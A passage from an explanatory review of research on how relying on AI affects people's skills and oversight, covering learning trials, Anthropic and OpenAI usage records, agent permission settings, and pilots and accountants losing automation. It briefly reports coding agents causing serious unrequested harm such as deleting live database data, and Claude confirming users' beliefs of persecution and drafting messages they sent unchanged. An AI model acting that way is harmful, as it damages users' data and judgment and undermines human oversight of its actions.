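Long use could also make people better at checking. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles the chatbot got wrong, so participants had no pattern to learn. Real AI systems are more reliable at some tasks than others, and an experienced user might learn to check an agent's research summaries closely and its charts hardly at all. She would still need to learn of enough of its mistakes to notice the difference. Checking would also be harder than in the experiments. A participant could test an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds, but a flaw in a refund rule might take an hour to find.

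In the Capitol Forum discussion, Shaw describes a slower process in which people start by delegating tasks that AI does well, such as coding, and see good results. They then come to rely on it for matters where it is less accurate, such as mental health, and may not notice that they have stopped using their own judgment. This is plausible, but his experiments couldn't test it because each participant was observed only once. Nave expects that any decline in people's capacity to judge and think deeply would also be slow. To detect it, researchers have to take the AI away and test what people can still do alone.

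## Experiments on what people can do after AI is removed

Several research teams have run such experiments on school students, programmers, management consultants and people recruited online. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a while, then give everyone the same test without it. The results of the people who never had AI show roughly how the others would have done had they never used it, which avoids the problem Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raised about plain before-and-after comparisons.

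If the AI group does worse on the final test, its members may have lost a skill they had before, may have failed to learn one that the others picked up during the session, or may be just as capable but give up sooner. These problems call for different responses. A programmer who never learned to find a certain kind of bug needs training, whereas one who gives up too soon may only need a better reason to persist.

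### Two chatbots in a maths class

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Over one term, each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed an earlier topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

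Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbook and notes, while others could also use GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third group had a tutor built on GPT-4, whose prompt contained the correct solutions, students' common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

On the practice problems, students with only books and notes averaged 28 out of 100. The ordinary chatbot raised the average by 48%, to about 42, and the tutor raised it by 127%, to about 65. On the exam, students who had practised with only books and notes averaged 32. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot averaged about 27, 17% lower, and those who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

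The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores with it learned no more than students with a textbook. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have looked very successful. Students were also too optimistic about their exam results. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse, and those with the tutor thought they had done better. Both tools narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the researchers found no such effect on the exam.

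Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem with the ordinary chatbot was that students used it as a "crutch", finishing the practice problems without engaging with the maths. The chatbot also gave many wrong answers. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time. If these mistakes had misled students, they should have done worst on the exam problems that resembled the ones GPT-4 got wrong. But mistakes in GPT-4's reasoning, which sharply lowered practice scores, had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, and there was only weak evidence that its arithmetic mistakes affected them.

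The tutor's results fit this explanation, because the tutor was designed not to give answers away. But it also had the correct solutions, so comparing the two tools isn't enough to tell which difference protected the students. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to get answers any way they could. A current model would get far more of these problems right, so copying from it would raise practice scores even more.

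### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool if AI helps them use it for the first time. The 52 participants coded in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why some code fails.

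Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The 17% figure from the Turkish classes is a different measure, because it was a percentage of a low score and amounted to about 5 points out of 100.

The programmers with AI learned less, and they finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent as much as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI did help slower people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

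The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Programmers need this skill to review an agent's work. The people without AI had run into more errors while writing their programs and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

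| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
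| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first three groups averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI, so half of the users seem to have learned as much as they would have alone. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those curious enough to ask how a library works might have done better than average without AI too. The best-scoring group had only two people. They began by having the AI write the code, as the four delegators did, but then asked it questions, so a few questions afterwards may be enough to prevent the loss. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to ask such questions.

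Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because the user of an agent doesn't have to spend time working out what to ask. They didn't test this.

The researchers also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a clearer warning. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check recordings of people's screens. The pilots weren't designed to study the pull of convenience, but they show how strong it can be, because the people who used AI had agreed to take part in a study, knew the rule and broke it within about an hour.

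### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Two were on fractions, which most adults learned at school, and one was on reading.

In the first experiment, people recruited online were given fifteen fraction problems. Some could consult GPT-5 on the first twelve, then lost access without warning for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and receive one. Participants could skip any problem and lost no money for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that a person had stopped trying.

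People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others. But part of this gap may have come from how the researchers decided whose results to count. To study only people who could do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from the AI. This rule and an attention check removed only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the other group, which probably lost many of its weakest members.

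The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this problem. Everyone began with three easy problems and no AI, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong. Together, this exclusion and the attention check removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. This time, the people without AI also had a sidebar. It showed the solutions to the easy problems, which they had already seen, and it disappeared before the final test, as the AI did. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

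The table shows how the groups did on the final problems in all three experiments, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the second fraction experiment, which was the better of the two, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, so that experiment doesn't show that AI made people in general give up sooner. The reading experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 201 people answered questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. The researchers also counted a question as skipped if someone answered it in under five seconds, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

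Giving up doesn't explain the whole loss. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for those who hadn't used it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels like more effort once people have seen an AI solve problems in seconds. If so, each use of AI would make the next one more tempting. Annoyance could also explain some of the skipping, because the AI group had suddenly lost something useful, while the other group had lost only a list of solutions it had already seen. People who know in advance that they will have to work alone might react differently.

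### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65%, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the AI solved 89%. Those who had asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints and 7% for the group that never had access to AI. None of these groups had differed significantly on the easy problems at the start.

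The loss was therefore concentrated among people who had asked for answers, but this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused it. People who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had AI, though both groups had worked through the same earlier problems without help. The AI can't have taught them fractions, since they didn't use it, so they were presumably better at fractions or more determined from the start, and the three easy problems didn't detect this difference. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may already have been weaker or less motivated. Liu and colleagues also warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

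The average loss of 6 points across the whole AI group is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. If the whole loss fell on the 61% who asked for answers, they lost an average of about 10 points. That would account for most of the 12-point gap between them and the group that never had AI, but this estimate assumes that the AI neither helped nor harmed the rest of the AI group.

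The Turkish trial provides better evidence about hints because the students didn't choose which chatbot they got. Students whose chatbot would give them answers did worse on the exam than those whose chatbot gave only hints. The researchers' analysis of GPT-4's mistakes makes it unlikely that its wrong answers were the main reason.

### Consultants doing a data scientist's work

People who can always use AI may not care how well they would do without it. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial in which AI let consultants at Boston Consulting Group do work they had never learned to do. More than 60% of the participants had never written code or knew only the basics.

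In spring 2024, the researchers trained one group of consultants to use ChatGPT for technical problems and another to use Google and websites that programmers rely on. Each consultant then got two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were to clean up data by writing Python code, find mistakes in a statistical analysis, and predict football results. The researchers designed them so that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, would get them wrong on its own. In total, 487 consultants completed both of their tasks.

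Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the other group on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. Their coding scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI.

Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer extra strength only while it is on. In announcing the results, BCG (2024) said the consultants could "instantly expand their aptitude for new tasks". This fairly describes their performance with ChatGPT, but there is no sign that their performance without it improved.

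There is no sign that it got worse either. The consultants without ChatGPT struggled for up to three hours and did no better on the questions. The researchers asked the technical questions only at the end, so they can't tell whether neither group learned much or both learned the same amount. The test could also easily have missed a modest difference, because it had only five questions and many consultants would already have known the answer to one of them, the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses.

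The trial is therefore good evidence for delegation in one respect. People with little training did work close to a professional standard, and they lost no knowledge as far as the researchers could measure. An employer who needs data cleaned this week may be very happy with that result.

However, the consultants who had used ChatGPT became worse at judging what it could do. The researchers described four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve and asked how likely it was to solve each one. Consultants who had used ChatGPT gave answers 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did, even though they had just spent hours on tasks that GPT-4 couldn't do alone. If they used it for similar work in future, they might check it too little, and when they did check, they would lack a data scientist's knowledge.

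### When AI helps people learn

Other researchers have found that people can do better alone after using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Students in half of the sessions could use AI tools such as ChatGPT, and about 68% of them did. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

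Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On another test a week later, without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Graders also rated their second essay, written unaided, higher for style and relevance. Access to AI led more students to break the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

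The results may differ from those of the Turkish trial because of what the AI did for the students. In Turkey, the chatbot could do the task that the exam would test. The undergraduates were tested on the topic, and much of the effort AI saved them was in writing. With AI, they spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Offloading one part of a task can improve unassisted performance if it leaves more time for the part a person is trying to learn.

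How students used AI seemed to matter here too. Contractor and Reyes distinguish students who worked with the AI, for example by asking for explanations, from those who had it do the work. The first group's gains on the test lasted through the following week. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but the improvement disappeared without it. As in the other trials, students chose for themselves how to use the AI. Gains also tended to be larger for students with better grades, so even helpful AI might widen the gap between strong and weak students.

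*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-service staff who worked with an AI system that suggested what to say. It found that they resolved 15% more problems on average, with the largest gains among less experienced staff. When the system broke down, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

An outage is like an unplanned version of the final test in the trials. New staff also get faster with experience, so practice, rather than the AI, may explain some of the improvement over their earlier speed. But the result is plausible. Staff who see a suggested reply to every complaint read worked examples all day and still have to decide whether each one suits the customer. They also see the same kinds of complaint repeatedly, which gives them many chances to remember a good answer. A programmer who hands a whole repair to an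 agent sees far less of how the agent reached its solution.

### Skills that take years to lose

Most of these trials measured whether people formed a new skill or consolidated a recent one. The programmers, consultants and undergraduates were working on something unfamiliar, and the Turkish students were practising topics they had covered earlier in the course. Liu and colleagues measured whether people gave up sooner.

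None of the trials shows people losing a skill they had held for years. The fraction experiments come closest, but a quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had just worked through eleven problems by themselves, and that practice may be why they did better on the final three. The evidence that experienced people get worse at their jobs comes mainly from field studies, such as those of practising doctors.

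The final tests also came soon after people had used AI. The programmers took their quiz within minutes, and the Turkish students sat each exam at the end of the same session. Only Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a week. Someone who misses an hour of practice might make up for it the next time she does the task by hand, but the loss could grow if she never does it by hand again. None of the trials followed people for years, so they can't distinguish between these outcomes.

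None of the researchers asked people to supervise an AI after they had missed out on practice. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest to testing this, since they required people to find faults in code. Someone who does badly on them would probably also miss an agent's mistakes, but a real reviewer can run the code, look things up or ask a second AI.

A trial lasting years would need a group of people willing to avoid AI throughout. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about a third of the no-AI group used AI even though they only had to avoid it for one session.

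## Usage records from deployed AI

Few people would agree to go without AI for years so that researchers could compare them with people who use it. But AI companies already have records of what millions of users do, often over many months and on work that matters to them. Researchers can use these records to see whether people hand over more to AI over time, but not how the same people would have fared without it, because everyone in the records uses AI. The most detailed records also come from a single company, Anthropic.

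### How a model classifies the records

To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers generally don't read the conversations they study. They have Claude answer set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as how much freedom the user gave it or whether the task succeeded, and then look at the combined answers. They also leave out any kind of task that only a few customers perform, which hides unusual uses.

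For the Economic Index, Claude assigns each conversation to one of five types. Two count as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user asks for something, such as a translation, and gets it with little back-and-forth. In "feedback loops", the user asks for a task and then for changes, for example asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The other three types count as augmentation. One of them, in which the user and Claude work through a task over several rounds, is hard to distinguish from a feedback loop, so a change of one or two percentage points in automation's share between reports may not reflect a real change in use.

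When Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels by hand, those saying that no human was involved in an action were nearly always correct, but Claude sometimes labeled an action as involving a human when it didn't. Estimates of how often people stay involved are therefore probably too high.

### A steady share in chat

The first Economic Index report came out in February 2025 and the latest in June 2026. The chat figures up to November 2025 come from Anthropic's January report (2026), and those for February 2026 come from PPC Land and from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The last column covers the API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The 77% figure comes from Anthropic's September report (2025).

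| Conversations from | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | No figure |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Mostly automation |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Sharp fall in automation |

The share of directive conversations in chat rose from 27% to 39% in the seven months to August 2025, then fell to 32% over the next three months. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, but automation in chat rose by only three percentage points over the whole period.

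Experience doesn't seem to make people delegate more in chat either. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users made fewer directive requests and worked through more tasks in several rounds, the opposite of what Anthropic had suggested a year before. Their conversations also succeeded about four percentage points more often, after adjusting for task, model and country. They may have learned that collaboration works better, or people who got poor results may have quit, leaving the more successful users in the group.

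The fall in API automation is harder to interpret. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large share of the API traffic Anthropic sampled. Claude Code splits each job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so the fall may reflect the makeup of the sample more than how businesses were using Claude.

### Work that moves to agents

The share of tasks that people delegate in chat can stay steady while delegation overall rises sharply, if work moves to other products. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chatbot and delegate 45 of them. A year later, they give 30 of those tasks to an agent and delegate them all, including 16 that they used to work through step by step. They delegate 31 of the 70 tasks still in chat. The delegated share in chat has fallen from 45% to 44%, but people now delegate 61 of the 100 tasks.

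Something like this seems to be happening with code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude's chat product and rose by 14% in the API. Meanwhile, casual users were joining, and personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of chat between November and February. The 53% in February 2026 therefore came from quite different people and tasks than the 56% a year earlier. The shift in coding work could also explain why longer-standing users delegate less in chat, if they now use Claude Code for the work they want to delegate.

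Anthropic's June 2026 report doesn't update the overall split in its main text, but it compares the same kinds of work across products. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

Claude also rated how much it had been left to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people leaving more to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained, so more capable models don't explain the whole gap.

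People choose which product to use, so those who want to hand over a whole blog post may prefer Claude Code. A single prompt can also contain a page of careful instructions, and the user may spend an hour rewriting the result in another program. Even so, a writer can change direction many times over 13 rounds, but with one prompt has to wait until the draft is finished.

OpenAI's records show a similar move to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT use with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The table shows how far different groups had moved to Codex by June.

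| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Users at other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The 17.3% figure was barely above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The last column measures how much text the AI generates, and agents generate a lot while working, so it exaggerates the share of tasks that people give to them. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits and work for the company that makes the product. Their use may show where other organisations are heading, but it is poor evidence of what most workers would choose.

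The tasks are getting longer too. Axios reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues found this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. However, a model estimated the task lengths, and the sample covered only 0.1% of individual users.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

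Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some evidence of how closely people watch the work they hand over, which the amount of work alone doesn't show. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, meaning Claude didn't have to ask before acting. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so users had to choose automatic approval.

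More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

The longest 0.1% of turns also grew. Their minimum length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then dropped slightly as many new users arrived. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that growing trust or ambition contributed to it. The median turn, however, stayed at about 45 seconds.

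These figures could mean that people become complacent, as the convenience argument predicts, or that they learn to supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation because complacent users should interrupt less. It also found that its own staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that their growing trust was at least partly justified.

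But many interruptions have little to do with oversight. Claude classified 500,000 of them and attributed 32% to users supplying missing context or corrections, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% to users having enough help already or wanting to take the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interrupting an agent works only if the user is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. A programmer can halt a long rewrite of her refund code, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it.

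The comparison also relies on unusually heavy users. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before that. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% may therefore come from cautious users leaving rather than from users changing their habits.

Both readings could be true of the same person. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did this more often. So did those who knew of security or privacy problems, which suggests that warnings alone may not help much. The sample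 wasn't representative, and people may overstate how carefully they review code. Still, the pattern makes sense, because developers see the code again when they test it but may never see the effects of an action.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions taken by agents that customers had built through its API. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. People seem to be least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot, perhaps because approving each step is impractical when a task has hundreds. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, and some of these may have been tests.

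Claude Code also does some of the supervising, by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps a user who isn't watching, as long as Claude recognises when it is unsure. Training an agent to ask fewer questions would remove part of this protection, and users might welcome the change.

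### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to list the important decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to build it, such as which files to change. This is close to the division of labour that Licklider wanted, with people setting goals and judging results.

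It is also the arrangement in which a person can feel in charge of work she no longer follows, as the programmer's five options showed. Claude took about ten actions per prompt, and about 16 when it had also taken over most of the planning.

People who knew the subject got more work from each prompt. A prompt typically led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success that Claude could verify, for example through passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

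This supports the case for delegation, since the people who handed over the most per prompt also got the best results. It also gives users a reason to maintain their knowledge. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert. The knowledge that mattered was knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to follow could count as an expert without being able to write the program.

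These usage records don't measure how well people work without AI. A programmer could be losing her ability to write code while her records stayed the same or even improved, as long as the agent kept succeeding.

### Permission prompts and a new default

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take an action. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for actions as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

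The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are harmless. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has an automated reviewer for the same purpose. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Claude Code's users refuse about 3%. The two products send different actions for review, but a careful reviewer might well approve about as many requests as a careless one while refusing different ones. The evidence that users review carelessly comes mainly from Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

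Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

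People who write these rules stop seeing many approval requests, whether or not they have tired of them. A rule also stays in effect after its author has forgotten it. A programmer who allows Python commands while the agent is tidying up test files has also allowed them when it later works with the customer database.

Anthropic responded by making auto mode, in which the automated check replaces most prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. People who had already chosen another default could keep it. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on these plans, so the change now reaches people who aren't programmers. Cursor has also made its automated reviewer the default for new users.

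Auto mode is less drastic than turning off permission checks, because something still reviews the agent's actions. It is probably an improvement for people who had already allowed almost everything, since it ignores their broadest rules and so keeps commands from skipping the check. But new users now start with an agent that rarely asks them anything. Before August, users had to choose that setting, and many did so only after hundreds of sessions. New users may never learn what the agent normally does, and future usage records will be weaker evidence of how far people trust it, because many will have just kept the default.

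Anthropic's main evidence from real use is that serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting data from a live database. The sessions are from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Because Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged the sessions, the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

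The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged one mode more often than the other. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in about 6 and 7 of every 100,000, respectively, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Its experiment with testers is stronger evidence for auto mode because the check and the people were tested on the same commands.

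### More output than people can read

Even careful users have limited time to review the work of AI agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic employees put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. If the agents' output doubled again, reading it would take the whole week.

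Agents in Claude sessions at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Removing the wait would make the average session five times faster, whereas making the agents infinitely fast would shorten it by only 20%. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to have agents ask fewer questions, even if every question is worth answering.

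So far, employees have responded partly by changing how they supervise. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. This kind of supervision is closer to what Bainbridge's plant operators did than to a programmer reading code. It may work well while employees still remember how to do the work themselves.

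### Handing over personal judgment

People hand tasks to coding agents, but they can also let a chatbot decide what they believe, what they value or what they say to their families. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to search 1.5 million conversations from its consumer chat product for ones that could lead someone to a false view of reality, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

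Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality (roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample), one in 2,100 had severe potential to distort their value judgments (700), and one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions (250). Mild cases were much more common, at about one in 50 to one in 70. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

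Even one conversation in 6,000 is a large number of conversations, because so many people use chatbots. But accepting help with a difficult message isn't necessarily a loss of control. Someone who struggles to write may have used the help to say exactly what they meant, and a model can't reliably detect this from the transcript.

Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than usual. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had written, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. The researchers found that disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't establish why.

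These ratings give some real-world support to Mitchell and colleagues' concern about training on approval. Most people rate a conversation when it ends, before they have sent the message or seen their partner's reaction. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward it for advice that some users later wished they hadn't followed.

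## Field studies, incidents and surveys from working life

Some effects of handing work to a machine appear only years later. AI agents are too new for anyone to have relied on them for a decade, but pilots and accountants have relied on older kinds of automation for that long, so researchers could look for losses that build up slowly.

### Pilots without their computers

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer follows the route the pilots enter, and a warning system reports failed instruments. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested what 16 airline pilots could do without this help. The pilots had nearly 18,000 hours of flying on average, most of it in planes with a flight management computer. Each spent several hours in a Boeing 747 simulator while the researchers varied which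 systems were on.

The pilots could still steer well. Only two of them ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which calculates the control movements for them. When the pilots flew towards the airport without either, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They struggled more when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it.

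Navigating without the computer was harder, and only one of the 16 pilots did it without a significant error. Nearly all of them tuned in the right radio beacon and reached it, so they remembered how to work the older equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next. Seven missed, by at least two nautical miles, the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

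The researchers also made instruments fail while the warning system was off. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the five who didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 let the plane slow down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Noticing that something is wrong is evidently easier than working out what it is, and a programmer who sees that a refund looks odd still has to find the fault in the code.

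Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the results can't prove that their skills declined. Casner and colleagues compare the results with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots could still handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. The airline pilots showed a similar pattern, which makes it more likely that their skills had also declined, although they had kept flying and the 1971 pilots had not.

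An experimenter also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills only if they follow what the computer is doing. But easily distracted pilots might navigate badly whatever they normally do in the cockpit.

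Bainbridge worried about operators' manual skills and their ability to diagnose faults. These pilots were weaker at diagnosis, which is a concern for anyone supervising an AI agent, because that job is almost entirely diagnosis.

### Accountants who lost their software

For more than ten years, a Finnish IT firm with almost 1,000 employees used a program that calculated how much value equipment and other assets lost each year. Finnish rules allow this figure to differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and the mismatch grows if nobody adjusts for it. The program tracked both figures and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed the staff about what happened after the change for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018).

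After several months, the accountants noticed that figures in the balance sheet didn't match. Nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences for two years, because the old program had always done it automatically. The firm had left this function out of the new system as a "luxury feature" without realising what it was. The accountants could have objected, but they didn't know about it either. One of them explained, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically."

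They had chances to learn, but they rarely read the program's explanations of its logic because it worked so well. They also got little from training on new tax rules because they knew the vendor would update the program anyway.

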